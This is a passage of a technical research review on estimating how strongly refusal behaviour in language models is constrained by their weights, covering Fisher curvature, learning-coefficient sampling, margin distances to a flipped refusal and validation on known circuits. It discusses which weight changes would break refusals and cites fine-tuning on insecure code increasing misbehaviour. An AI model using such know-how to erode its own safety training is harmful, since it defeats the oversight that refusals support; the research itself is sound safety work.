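where *r* is the score of a sampled answer and *q* is its probability. Nobody has to differentiate the judge. Elliott and colleagues tested the coefficient on an agent that looks for cheese in a small grid, and it rose as the agent learned better routes.

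The identity is less convenient for refusal. If *r* is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, and a model gives an unsafe answer once in 100 times, only about one sample in 100 contributes to the gradient. The expected unsafe rate also has no minimum, because a network with a softmax output never reaches a refusal probability of exactly 1 and can always lower the rate a little by favoring refusal more.

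Nadaf also found judged scores too coarse because the judge used only about ten distinct values. Nadaf compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material. Judged misbehavior was no higher for the insecure code (1.8 to 5.2% of answers, against 4.5 to 8.0%). But on 69% of the prompt clusters, the first training step on the insecure code moved the log-probabilities further toward bad answers than the first step on the teaching material did. The log-probability measure was more sensitive here, but it compared fixed pairs of answers, so it can't show how often a model gives a bad answer when it writes its own answers. The judged score is probably best used at the end, to test directions found with a smooth loss.

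### Confident refusals look flat

Refusal can be treated as a choice between two outcomes, refusing and complying. A logit is the score a network gives an outcome before it converts scores to probabilities. If *z* is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, the refusal probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A small increase in *z* raises log *p* at a rate of 1 − *p* and lowers log(1 − *p*) at a rate of *p*.

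The true Fisher averages the squared rates over the outcomes that the model itself would produce:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data instead of the model's own outcomes. If every label is a refusal, only the rate for refusals counts, and the result is (1 − *p*)².

| Refusal probability *p* | *z* | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, refusal labels |
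|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

These are curvatures in *z*. If *g* is the gradient of *z* with respect to the weights, the true Fisher matrix for the prompt is *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ. As safety training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the true Fisher falls by a factor of 25 and the empirical one by 2,500, so a firmly trained refusal can look flat even if *z* remains as sensitive to the weights as before. Guo and colleagues report that safety training lowered the top eigenvalues of their empirical Fisher about a hundredfold in most layers. In this two-outcome model, a rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 would be enough to do that.

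The true and empirical Fisher matrices have long been confused. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) says that people often call the empirical version simply "the Fisher", though the true one is preferable whenever it is practical to compute. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) attributes this habit to the extra computation the true Fisher requires, which is several backward passes per input. The two matrices agree when a model matches the real distribution of labels and there is enough data. But *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns that when a model has enough capacity to fit every example, the individual gradients, and therefore the empirical Fisher, are near zero at the minimum, while the Hessian generally is not. Refusals that all carry the same label are easy to fit in this way.

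*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a fix for a method that protects important weights while a network learns new tasks. The fix reverses the sign of every logit before computing the gradient. With two outcomes, this changes (1 − *p*)² to *p*², which is 0.98 at *p* = 0.99. The score no longer vanishes for confident answers, but it is also no longer an estimate of how far the predictions move.

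Confidence also affects how much each prompt contributes. Suppose the model refuses 90 prompts with probability 0.99 and another 10 with probability 0.5, and *z* is equally sensitive to the weights on all of them. The 10 borderline prompts then contribute 74% of the trace of the true Fisher and 99.6% of the trace of the empirical Fisher, so the top eigenvectors would mostly describe requests on which the model was undecided. Replacing *p*(1 − *p*) with 1 for every prompt gives the plain average of *gg*ᵀ, which shows where the logits are sensitive regardless of confidence.

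### Distance to a flipped answer

The low curvature of a confident refusal is correct, because a small change in *z* leaves the model's predictions almost the same. But the quadratic formula is accurate only for small changes, and losing a refusal takes a large one. Bringing *p* from 0.99 to 0.5 requires *z* to fall by 4.6. The Fisher formula predicts a divergence of 0.10 for this change, but the actual value is 0.64.

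One can instead ask how far the weights must move before the answer flips. Call the difference *z* the margin. For a small weight change δ, the new margin is about *z* + *g*·δ, and the answer flips when this reaches zero. Since *g*·δ can be no more negative than −‖*g*‖‖δ‖, the shortest such change points directly against *g*, and its length is

distance ≈ *z* / ‖*g*‖.

Two prompts with ‖*g*‖ = 2 might be refused with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99. The true Fisher curvature along *g* is 0.96 for the weaker refusal and 0.04 for the firmer one, so the firmer one looks 24 times as flat. Flipping the firmer refusal takes a step of 2.3, more than eleven times the 0.20 needed to flip the weaker one.

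Work on image classifiers and other networks already connects margins to weight changes. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses the gap between the two top-scoring classes as an indicator of how robust a prediction is to altered weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a lower bound on the size of the weight change needed to flip a prediction. The simplest such bound replaces ‖*g*‖ with the largest value of the gradient norm in the region, which keeps the bound valid but often makes it pessimistic. The margin alone does not measure how far the weights must move to flip a prediction. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the same distinction for changes to the input, where the gap between logits can be large even when the decision boundary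 is close.

For a chat model, Guo and colleagues define a suitable margin at the first position of the answer as the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens minus the highest among a list of compliance tokens. They use it to trace refusal through the layers, but one could also take its gradient with respect to the weights. The margin misses a weight change that lowers both logits by the same amount, even if the change makes the model more likely to give a third kind of answer, such as nonsense.

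Like all raw curvature, the distance given by the formula depends on the units of the weights, because rescaling them changes ‖*g*‖. It is also the distance along the shortest route to a flip, which fine-tuning won't necessarily follow. Along a particular unit direction *v*, the distance is *z*/|*g*·*v*|, which is infinite, to first order, if *v* is at right angles to *g*. This version is more useful for predicting what a given fine-tuning run will do, but it requires knowing *v*. Each prompt has its own *g*, so a single step can break many refusals only if their gradients point in similar directions. The top eigenvectors of the average *gg*ᵀ would show whether they do.

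### Prompts and controls

A direction may be stiff on harmful prompts because of the harm, the topic, the phrasing of the request or the act of refusing. Telling these causes apart takes several sets of prompts.

| Set | Example request | In common with the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How to open a neighbor's lock unnoticed | – |
| Harmless, matched in form | How to open one's own lock without a key | Topic, length, phrasing |
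| Harmless, but refused | Tomorrow's winning lottery numbers | A refusal as the answer |
| Harmful, held-out category | How to forge a prescription | Harm and refusal, but a different topic |

A direction that is equally stiff on the question about one's own lock probably has to do with locks. One that is also stiff on the lottery question probably produces refusals of every kind. Such a direction still matters for safety, because a model that has lost the ability to refuse won't refuse harmful requests either, but it isn't specific to harm. It is also useful to include harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake because they sound dangerous, since the model presumably reacts to them as if they were harmful.

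Guo and colleagues compare harmful prompts with SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The SciQ questions differ from the harmful prompts in topic and form, and their target is a correct answer instead of a refusal. Refusals that open with nearly the same words may have similar gradients whatever the prompts are about, while answers to science questions share little wording. A difference between the two Fisher matrices could therefore come from the wording of the targets alone.

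Nadaf's controls are closer matches. To find how the model represents a reckless speaker, Nadaf ran identical response tokens through it twice, once after an instruction describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf built comparison sets for style and topic the same way, with as many variants. The style directions agreed across subject areas more than the reckless-speaker directions did (an overlap of 0.80 against 0.51), so agreement across areas was not enough to show that Nadaf had found anything beyond style. The better evidence was that about 82% of the reckless-speaker subspace lay outside the style subspace. In another comparison, a gradient from harmless chat pointed toward misbehavior slightly more than the gradient from insecure code did. Without that control, the insecure-code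 result would have looked like a sign of danger.

Testing on held-out categories of requests helps show whether the directions fit only the prompts used to find them. For example, one could choose directions using requests about weapons and fraud, then measure their stiffness on requests about drugs. Reworded copies of one request should stay in the same category and shouldn't count as independent data. Nadaf's 195 test rows came from 75 distinct prompts, and an apparent upper limit on one effect disappeared when the analysis counted prompts instead of rows.

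The choice of which part of the answer to score also matters. The first few tokens often determine the outcome. Guo and colleagues found that a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the ASR of a damaged model without changing its weights. Scoring only these tokens keeps later wording out of the loss, but it misses cases where the model opens with an apology and then complies. Over a whole answer, the KL divergences of the individual tokens add up to the divergence of the full text when averaged over answers sampled from the trained model. Using the sum avoids the dilution caused by dividing by length. But if the model refuses 99% of the time, only about one in 100 sampled answers contains compliance, and the rest of the measurement concerns how refusals continue.

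### Subtracting coefficients

Subtracting the coefficient for matched harmless prompts from the coefficient for harmful ones can undercount the directions that only safety uses, because directions that matter only for harmless prompts cancel them. Suppose both losses are quadratic and each set of prompts constrains 15 directions, 10 of them shared. Both coefficients are 7.5, so the difference is zero, even though five directions matter only for harmful prompts. As in the earlier two-weight example, subtracting the harmless coefficient from the coefficient on a mixture of the two sets does recover them. The mixture's coefficient is 10, so the difference is 2.5, which corresponds to five directions because each contributes one half.

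Even directions that the two sets share don't cancel in the estimates. For example, a shared direction might have ‖*g*‖ = 1, with the model refusing the harmful prompts with probability 0.99 and some harmless ones with probability 0.5. At τ*r*² = 100, this direction would contribute 0.25 on the harmful prompts and 0.48 on the harmless ones. The difference of −0.23 comes entirely from the model's differing confidence on the two sets. Measuring on the mixture doesn't fix this, because changing the mixture also changes the curvatures.

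### What a finite set of prompts misses

In the two-outcome model, each prompt adds one term *gg*ᵀ to the Fisher matrix, so 100 prompts can constrain at most 100 directions. The same limit applies to an empirical Fisher with one written refusal per prompt. A network with billions of weights will then have billions of directions with exactly zero measured curvature, even if refusals in general depend on thousands of them. With the model's full distribution over tokens, one prompt can constrain many directions, but the measurement again depends on how responses are worded.

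A small set of prompts can easily miss a rare constraint by chance. If a direction in weight space affects refusals on 1% of harmful prompts, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 500 prompts, the chance drops below 1%. More sampling doesn't help with prompts that the source never contains, such as requests in another language or disguised as fiction. Ji and colleagues caution that two data sets can have different coefficients even if both consist of strings from the same formal language. Two sets of harmful prompts can likewise constrain different weights, so moving the weights in a direction that barely changes the loss on one set may disrupt refusals on the other.

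## Estimating the coefficient by sampling, and how the estimates fail

So far we have assumed perfect draws from the local posterior. In practice, researchers approximate them with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is training with random noise added at every step. The approximation can be so poor that the estimate no longer describes the trained model.

### One chain, step by step

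Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the refined coefficient of one attention head on a set of harmful prompts. One run of the sampler, called a chain, goes as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights *w*\*.
2. Pick a random batch of the prompts and compute the gradient of its loss, ∇*L*_B(*w*).
3. Compute the step Δ*w* = −(η/2)[*n*β∇*L*_B(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √η ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is fresh standard normal noise for every weight.
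4. Set the step to zero for all weights outside the head, and add the rest to *w*.
5. Record the loss and go back to step 2.
6. At the end, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at *w*\*, and multiply by *n*β.

The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward their starting point, and the noise keeps them moving. If η is small, the chain is long, and the loss is well behaved, the visited weights approximately follow the local posterior.

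Wang and colleagues used η = 0.001, *n*β = 30 and γ = 200, with four chains of 200 steps each, and discarded none of the early steps. At these settings the γ term removes a tenth of the displacement at each step. Along a flat direction, the chain's position therefore stops depending on its starting point after a few dozen steps, and the spread levels off at about 0.07 per weight. Keeping the early steps lowers the estimate by only 2 or 3%.

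Stiff directions, where the curvature is high, are more of a problem. Along a direction with curvature μ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − η(*n*βμ + γ)/2, and the chain is unstable if this factor is below −1. At Wang and colleagues' settings, that happens when μ exceeds about 127. They report Hessian eigenvalues of up to about 5,000 for the full model during training, so some directions may have been unstable, though they estimated those eigenvalues from very little data. A step size small enough for a curvature of 5,000 would remove less than 0.3% of the displacement per step along flat directions, so 200 steps would be too few for them.

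### Chains that leave the trained model behind

Ji and colleagues checked how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B. They ran two chains for each of five components and two for the full model, at four points in training, which makes 48 chains per setting. The table compares the distance moved with the typical size of a weight in the same matrix. The last column gives the fully trained model's loss on closing brackets when all its weights could vary, which was 1.38 before sampling.

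| Settings | Distance moved, in typical weights | Chains that preserved predictions | Loss of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*β = 1.77, γ = 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| *n*β = 636, γ = 100, η = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| *n*β = 636, γ = 100, η = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, η = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the chain destroyed the model. Its loss was barely better than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. The gradient was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise at each step, so the weights wandered almost at random. Noise alone moves each weight by about √(η*s*) after *s* steps. For 160 steps at η = 0.00001 this is 0.04, while a typical weight in these experiments is 0.01 to 0.02.

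The run in the second row used the standard settings of a public software library and failed in a different way. The gradient was still much smaller than the noise, but its direction was consistent enough to train the model on the 128 strings in the data. The loss fell below its starting value, so the median estimate was negative, at −172. The model would fit a few hundred written refusals just as easily.

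Stronger localization keeps the model intact but removes most of the reason to use a sampler. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting changes in the weights to 5% of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. At *n*β = 636, the counting threshold γ/(*n*β) is then about 1,100, and a direction with curvature 10 contributes less than 0.005 to the estimate. The loss barely affects where the chain goes, so the draws come from the prior, the bell curve that the localization term describes. Their average rise in loss is still informative, but it is proportional to the Fisher trace, which one can compute without a sampler.

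Raising *n*β along with γ would bring the threshold back down. Ji and colleagues tried this on seven components with a sampler that used exact gradients and rejected bad steps. Most of the failures occurred at *n*β of 100,000 or more, where the stiffest directions required such small steps that the chains barely moved along the others.

These results are for one model, and the same settings could be harmless in a small network with larger weights. But Chen and Murfet used γ = 300 on Pythia-6.9B, which allows a spread of 0.058 per weight if the chain runs long enough. If that model's weights are as small as Pythia-1B's, this spread would also be several times the size of a typical weight.

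### Draws that preserve the predictions

Ji and colleagues address this problem by deciding in advance how much the model may change. They accept a weight change only if it shifts the predictions by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, the cross-entropy by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The same limits must hold when the weight change is scaled to a half and a quarter, and no weight matrix may change by more than half its typical size.

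They then replace the chain with independent draws. For each component they pick 128 random directions and move the weights both ways along each, which gives 256 draws. The size of the move, *r*, is a fraction of the typical weight. All 256 draws stayed within the limits for 99.96% of component-checkpoint pairs at *r* = 0.025, but for only 52% at *r* = 0.2.

Such draws follow the prior, not the local posterior. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each draw by e^(−τ*K*), where τ is *n*β and *K* is the draw's rise in loss, so draws with lower loss count more. The correction works only when τ is fairly small. If two draws have rises of 0.001 and 0.002, the first counts 2.7 times as much as the second at τ = 1,000, but about 10⁴³ times as much at τ = 100,000. A single draw then determines the whole estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore discard any setting where too few draws have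 substantial weight, which left them with 55% of their settings.

For higher τ, Ji and colleagues use the formula for quadratic losses, which needs only the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. An attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has over four trillion entries. That is too large to write out, but automatic differentiation can multiply the matrix by a vector without constructing it. Lanczos quadrature starts from a random vector, multiplies by the matrix repeatedly (32 times here), and uses the results to build a 32 × 32 matrix, whose eigenvalues are used in place of the full spectrum. Ji and colleagues averaged over four starting vectors. At τ*r*² = 1,000,000, the four estimates typically differed by only 1.4%.

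This gives a precise answer for every τ and *r*, but only for the quadratic part of the loss. To check the effect of the omitted higher-order terms, Ji and colleagues drew weight settings from the posterior of the quadratic approximation and measured their true loss. At τ*r*² = 10,000, the correction for these terms was 0.03% of the estimate. So, in this model and on this task, the learning coefficient estimate provided almost no information beyond curvature as long as the predictions stayed intact. The count of constrained directions had not leveled off by τ*r*² = 1,000,000 and grew even faster beyond it, by a factor of 6.7 over the next tenfold increase in τ*r*² and 8.4 over the one after.

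### A benchmark with known coefficients

The true coefficient is unknown for most networks, so estimates are hard to check. *From Global to Local* tests samplers on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients. These networks multiply their input by one matrix after another. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices give the same product.

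The benchmark has networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, placed at their most degenerate solutions. A set of smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 weights, also includes less degenerate solutions, for which the exact calculation soon becomes too slow as networks grow. Each test ran one chain of 50,000 steps and used only the last 5,000, with *n*β of about 72,000 and γ = 1.

All five samplers had an average error near zero at some step size. But in networks of 10 million weights, many plain SGLD chains broke down numerically at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes. When its step size is too large, it returns absurd estimates or no number at all, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. The same difference appeared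 in estimates of the coefficient for an attention head in a small language model.

Accuracy also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at the others. The RMSProp variant overestimated it at the less degenerate ones, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

The benchmark shows that sampling can recover the coefficient in a network with 100 million weights, but it doesn't validate the settings used on language models. The ratio *n*β/γ was about 72,000 in the benchmark and 0.15 in Wang and colleagues' study. Also, the coefficient of a deep linear network is always half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the set of perfect solutions. The benchmark therefore doesn't test losses such as *w*⁴, whose coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Such losses have one of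 the kinds of degeneracy that distinguish the learning coefficient from a count of constrained directions.

### Noise from small batches

A chain usually records the loss on a small batch, which varies from batch to batch even when the weights stay the same. In the usual estimate, this noise averages out over a long chain. Any error in the loss at the trained weights remains, because the same value is subtracted from every draw. If the batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.05 and *n*β is 30, measuring the loss at the trained weights on a single batch adds an error of about 1.5 to the estimate. Averaging over 800 batches reduces this to about 0.05.

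Another estimator doesn't use the starting loss. If the rises in loss follow the gamma distribution that the volume law implies, their variance is λ/(*n*β)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (*n*β)² gives λ. Batch noise does not average out here, because it adds to the variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) corrects for this by evaluating several independent batches at each weight setting, using the spread among them to estimate how much of the total variance is noise, and subtracting that amount.

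Cai first tested the correction on the loss *u*², with artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002, 64 evaluations per setting and *n*β = 10,000. The noise should add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The correction lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. The correct value for this chain was 0.55, slightly above the exact coefficient of 0.5 because of the finite step size. For *u*²*v*², the correction lowered the estimate from 6.68 to 0.43, and the correct value was 0.42.

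In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, correcting for batch noise reversed the trend in the estimated coefficient. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at epoch 40.

The correction does not remove any errors in the chain itself, including the displacement that Ji and colleagues found. The variance estimator can also hide the negative sign that warns of a slope. On a uniform slope, the usual estimate is negative, and the variance estimate has the same size but is positive. At epoch 1, when the networks were still far from a minimum, the usual estimate was −3,161 and the variance estimate was 1,385. Researchers should compute both for refusals, because the trained weights may well be on a slope.

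The variance estimate also gives less weight to weak constraints than the usual estimate does. For a quadratic loss at its minimum, a direction whose curvature is a tenth of the threshold adds 0.045 to the usual estimate and 0.004 to the variance estimate. This gives the variance estimate a sharper cutoff, but makes it worse at detecting the shallow curvature of confident refusals.

### Why researchers trust the order more than the values

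Wang and colleagues are more confident in the order of their estimates than in the values, and the benchmark gives some direct support for this. For the RMSProp variant in the larger networks, the estimates were already mostly in the right order at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

An error that affects all components alike changes the estimates but not their order, and Ji and colleagues' results also support this. When they averaged only the last 60 steps of their SGLD chains instead of all of them, the typical estimate rose by a factor of 1.89, but the two rankings of the 144 components correlated at 0.994. With the more careful sampler, doubling or halving *r* or τ changed the values roughly in proportion to τ*r*², and the rankings still correlated at 0.975 or higher.

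Wang and colleagues also compared their estimates with the Hessian trace, which ranked the heads similarly at the end of training. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while SGLD uses first derivatives at many points, so the two methods are unlikely to have the same errors.

But a stable ranking can still be misleading. Ji and colleagues repeated their measurement with equal-sized changes to every weight instead of changes proportional to the typical weight in each matrix. The two rankings correlated at only 0.72 on artificial bracket strings and 0.56 on brackets in natural text. So which component ranks as most constrained depends partly on the choice of units.

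The order can also reflect something other than the geometry near the trained weights. Ji and colleagues' SGLD estimates for the full model, taken at 154 points in training, correlated at about −0.99 with the model's ordinary loss. Every chain ruined the model and ended at a similar loss, so the estimate was largely a constant minus the starting loss. It would have produced a smooth, repeatable curve whatever the local geometry. This explanation fits much less well after the first 2,000 training steps, when the starting loss varied less.

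### With a few hundred harmful prompts

A set of 300 harmful prompts is small enough to use in full at every step, which removes batch noise. The own-prediction loss also helps because it is lowest at the trained weights, so the starting loss does not need to be measured and the chain cannot find weights with a lower loss.

The remaining noise comes from the choice of prompts. When the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, it is an average over prompts. In the earlier example, where borderline refusals make up a tenth of the prompts but most of the trace, the standard error with 300 prompts is about 12% of the estimate. Running more chains doesn't reduce this error. Ji and colleagues ran four chains per component on only 177 closing brackets from natural text, and the chains for every component passed their agreement test. This shows that the sampler was precise for those 177 positions,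 but it doesn't show that another 177 would give the same result. Resampling the prompts with replacement and recomputing the estimate would measure the error from the choice of prompts. When comparing two heads, one should resample the difference between their estimates, since the same unusual prompts affect both.

The limit on how far predictions may move would also work better if it applied to each prompt rather than to the average. If every refusal starts with probability 0.99, an average divergence of 0.02 allows them all to fall to about 0.956, which seems safe, but it also allows nine of the 300 to fall to 0.5 while the others stay the same. A second limit, on ordinary text, would exclude draws that damage the model in general.

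A sweep over several values of *n*β and γ shows whether a ranking depends on the threshold. The samplers require new chains for each pair of values. The table gives the computation required for one pair, using the published numbers of steps and a model with 144 components.

| Method | Work per component | Work for 144 components |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD, as in Wang and colleagues | 800 gradient steps | 115,200 |
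| Careful sampler, as in Ji and colleagues | 3,072 loss evaluations on all the data | 442,368 |
| Lanczos quadrature, as in Ji and colleagues | 128 matrix–vector products on all the data | 18,432 |

Trying three values of each setting would take SGLD about a million gradient steps in total. The Lanczos calculation only has to run once, because the same spectrum can be used for every setting. Each matrix-vector product takes a few times as much compute as a gradient, and the method has to store 32 vectors, each with one entry per weight. That is manageable for a single component, but for a whole chat model with seven billion weights, the vectors would take up about 1.8 terabytes in double precision.

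If the loss distinguishes only refusing from complying, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix can be computed without sampling. There is at most one per prompt, and they equal the nonzero eigenvalues of a 300 × 300 matrix of inner products between the prompts' gradients, with each gradient scaled by its confidence factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300). The calculation takes one gradient per prompt and also gives the stiff directions as weighted sums of those gradients. A sampler would then be needed only to test whether the loss departs from its quadratic approximation at the distances of interest.

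## Tests of restricted coefficients against known mechanisms

An accurate estimate helps locate refusal only if the components it ranks as most constrained are the ones refusal depends on. Researchers can check for this agreement on simpler behaviors, where other methods have already identified the components responsible. Wang and colleagues did this in a small language model, and Ji and colleagues did it in Pythia-1B. Neither model had any safety training, so the results apply to refusal only by analogy.

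### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues' model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on text from the Pile. To find out what each head does, they ablated it, replacing its output with its average over the data, and looked for a common pattern in the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. In the first layer, two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token. The model's other eleven heads are "multigram" heads, which complete memorized phrases, such as "Chamber of Commerce", or close brackets and quotation marks.

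They then estimated the weight-refined LLC of each head throughout training. Heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads by type. In the second layer, the multigram heads with higher final estimates had memorized more phrases. The clustering involved some judgment, since there were only eight curves per layer and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. But heads from three further training runs also mostly fell into the correct clusters from this run.

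The result more relevant to refusal comes from changing the data. On the training text, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 (layer:head, both counted from zero) ended up with nearly the same estimate. On code from GitHub, 1:6 had a clearly higher estimate than 1:7. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that 1:6 had specialized in patterns common in code. They tested this by ablating each head and looking at which predictions got worse. The predictions that depended on 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

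The estimates on code also suggested that 1:7 had formed several thousand steps before 1:6. To check this, the researchers measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier context. When they ablated either 1:6 or 1:7, this advantage developed at about the time the other's estimate on code peaked.

So two components that looked alike on ordinary data differed on chosen data, and an intervention gave a plausible reason. A similar result would be desirable for refusal, but the evidence here is limited. The check on specialization uses examples and doesn't measure how much each head matters for predicting code. Two of the four training runs produced only one induction head, so the comparison could be repeated in only one other run.

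Changing the data was much less informative when all the weights could vary. Wang and colleagues estimated the whole model's coefficient on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and text in other languages, and each curve was close to the training-text curve shifted up or down. Only code gave a curve with a different shape. Most harmful requests are ordinary English sentences, so the whole-model curve measured on them could easily be another shifted copy of the training-text curve.

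### A simpler model as the data

The chosen data can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same text and used its predictions as the targets for the two-layer model. The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. A one-layer model can learn short phrases but not patterns that require heads in different layers to work together, so the estimate should show roughly how tightly the short phrases constrain each head.

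Early in training, these estimates were similar to those on real text. Later they fell below the real-text estimates for every head. The drop was large for the induction, previous-token and current-token heads, which makes sense because their function had changed from completing simple phrases. It was also large for the multigram heads in the first layer, which was surprising because ablations suggested that they were still completing phrases.

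Wang and colleagues proposed that these first-layer heads had started passing information to second-layer heads that handle more complicated patterns, such as head 1:5, which closes brackets. To test this, they disrupted the first-layer multigram heads only along the path into 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the point in training where the estimates had predicted a change of role. The effect on brackets without nesting had become small by the end of training.

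Here the researchers used the estimates to find something that ordinary ablation had missed. The drop is harder to interpret, because the two-layer model is not at a minimum of this loss. It has learned patterns that the one-layer model doesn't predict, and distance from the minimum lowers an estimate regardless of what the head does. A safety version of the experiment could use the same model's predictions from before safety training as the targets, to see which components still support the old behavior. It would have the same problem, because safety training deliberately moves the weights away from that minimum.

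### Whether simpler measurements would have done as well

At the end of training, the Hessian trace on the training text ranked the heads much as the coefficient did. It also partly separated the types of heads during training, though with noisier curves. On code, the trace was so noisy that Wang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suspect a problem with their method, because some earlier runs with less computation gave cleaner curves. So we don't know whether plain curvature also separates head 1:6 from head 1:7, the comparison that matters most for measurements on chosen data.

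Ablation is another alternative, and it takes less compute. Wang and colleagues tried replacing each head's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on a different input. The third method ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the coefficient. The coefficient distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, but ablation was better at showing that head 0:0 had an unusual role for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces.

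In this model, a researcher who wanted only a final ranking could have used ablation. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to a head's weights and seldom deletes its output, so the coefficient might still predict fine-tuning damage better than ablation does, though neither the trace nor the ablations test this.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known solution. The input is a string of nested brackets of four types, and the model must predict the next closing bracket. The standard algorithm keeps a list, called a stack, of the brackets still open and closes the most recent one first. Pythia-1B's top prediction was right at 59.5% of scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal, and it ranked the right closing bracket above the other three types 86% of the time.

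They worked out which components do this without using any geometry. First they set each component's output to zero in turn. Then they started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. With further tests, they assigned 26 of the 144 components to five stages:

1. Encode the current bracket.
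2. Update the stack.
3. Read the type of the most recent open bracket.
4. Convert it to the matching closing bracket.
5. Shape the final prediction.

To check the second stage, they removed the directions that encode the stack from the outputs of its components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The description is incomplete, since keeping only the directions they had identified preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket.

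They then tested whether the components with the highest LLC estimates also mattered most. They measured a component's importance by the KL divergence caused by setting its output to zero, on the same inputs as the LLC estimate. For the fully trained model, the rank correlation between LLC estimate and importance was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. It was 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs.

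This agreement is decent, but it mostly supports curvature as a measure. The estimates used τ*r*² = 10, where nearly every direction is below the counting threshold. Their ranking correlated at 0.997 with the Fisher trace's, so computing the trace alone would have given the same result.

### Brackets in natural text

On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and to −0.18 among the heads alone. The measurement covers only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues did not identify a circuit on natural text. However, removing the stack directions lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model uses some of the same mechanism on natural text.

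To test whether ablation is too drastic to compare with a measure of small changes, Ji and colleagues reduced each component's output by only 1%. The correlation was still just 0.19. They point out that an ablation changes the output along one direction, whereas the LLC estimate averages over every direction in the component's weights. A component can therefore be sensitive to many weight changes without being sensitive to having its output removed.

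The choice of units, which can reorder the components, also affected the correlation with ablation. The first row gives the main experiment.

| Size of the weight changes | Artificial strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the typical weight | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Equal for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The second version also used a different overall size of change. But both sets of estimates were almost proportional to a Fisher trace, and in that range the overall size barely affects the ranking, so the difference probably comes from the units. The theory does not determine which units are right for refusal. Choosing the version that agrees best with ablations on harmful prompts would still require running those ablations.

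The estimates also depend on the choice of loss. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 components with a narrower loss that depended only on the model's choice among the four closing brackets. The typical estimate fell to 68% of its previous value on the artificial strings and to 0.06% on natural text. Almost everything the original loss had measured on natural text concerned something else, such as whether to close a bracket at all. The own-prediction loss on refusals could have the same defect, because it is sensitive to wording.

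### Following the components through training

Training changes both a component's geometry and its causal role, which allows a stricter test. If a component becomes more important between two checkpoints, its geometry should change at the same time. Ji and colleagues measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. They correlated changes in geometry with changes in importance between neighboring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, weight scale and training step.

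The table gives median correlations between each of three geometric measures and changes in ablation effects. The first measure is the Fisher trace. The second is the count of constrained directions, which is the LLC estimate at τ*r*² = 1,000,000. The third is the gain Fisher, which is the curvature of the KL divergence as one scales a component's whole output slightly up or down.

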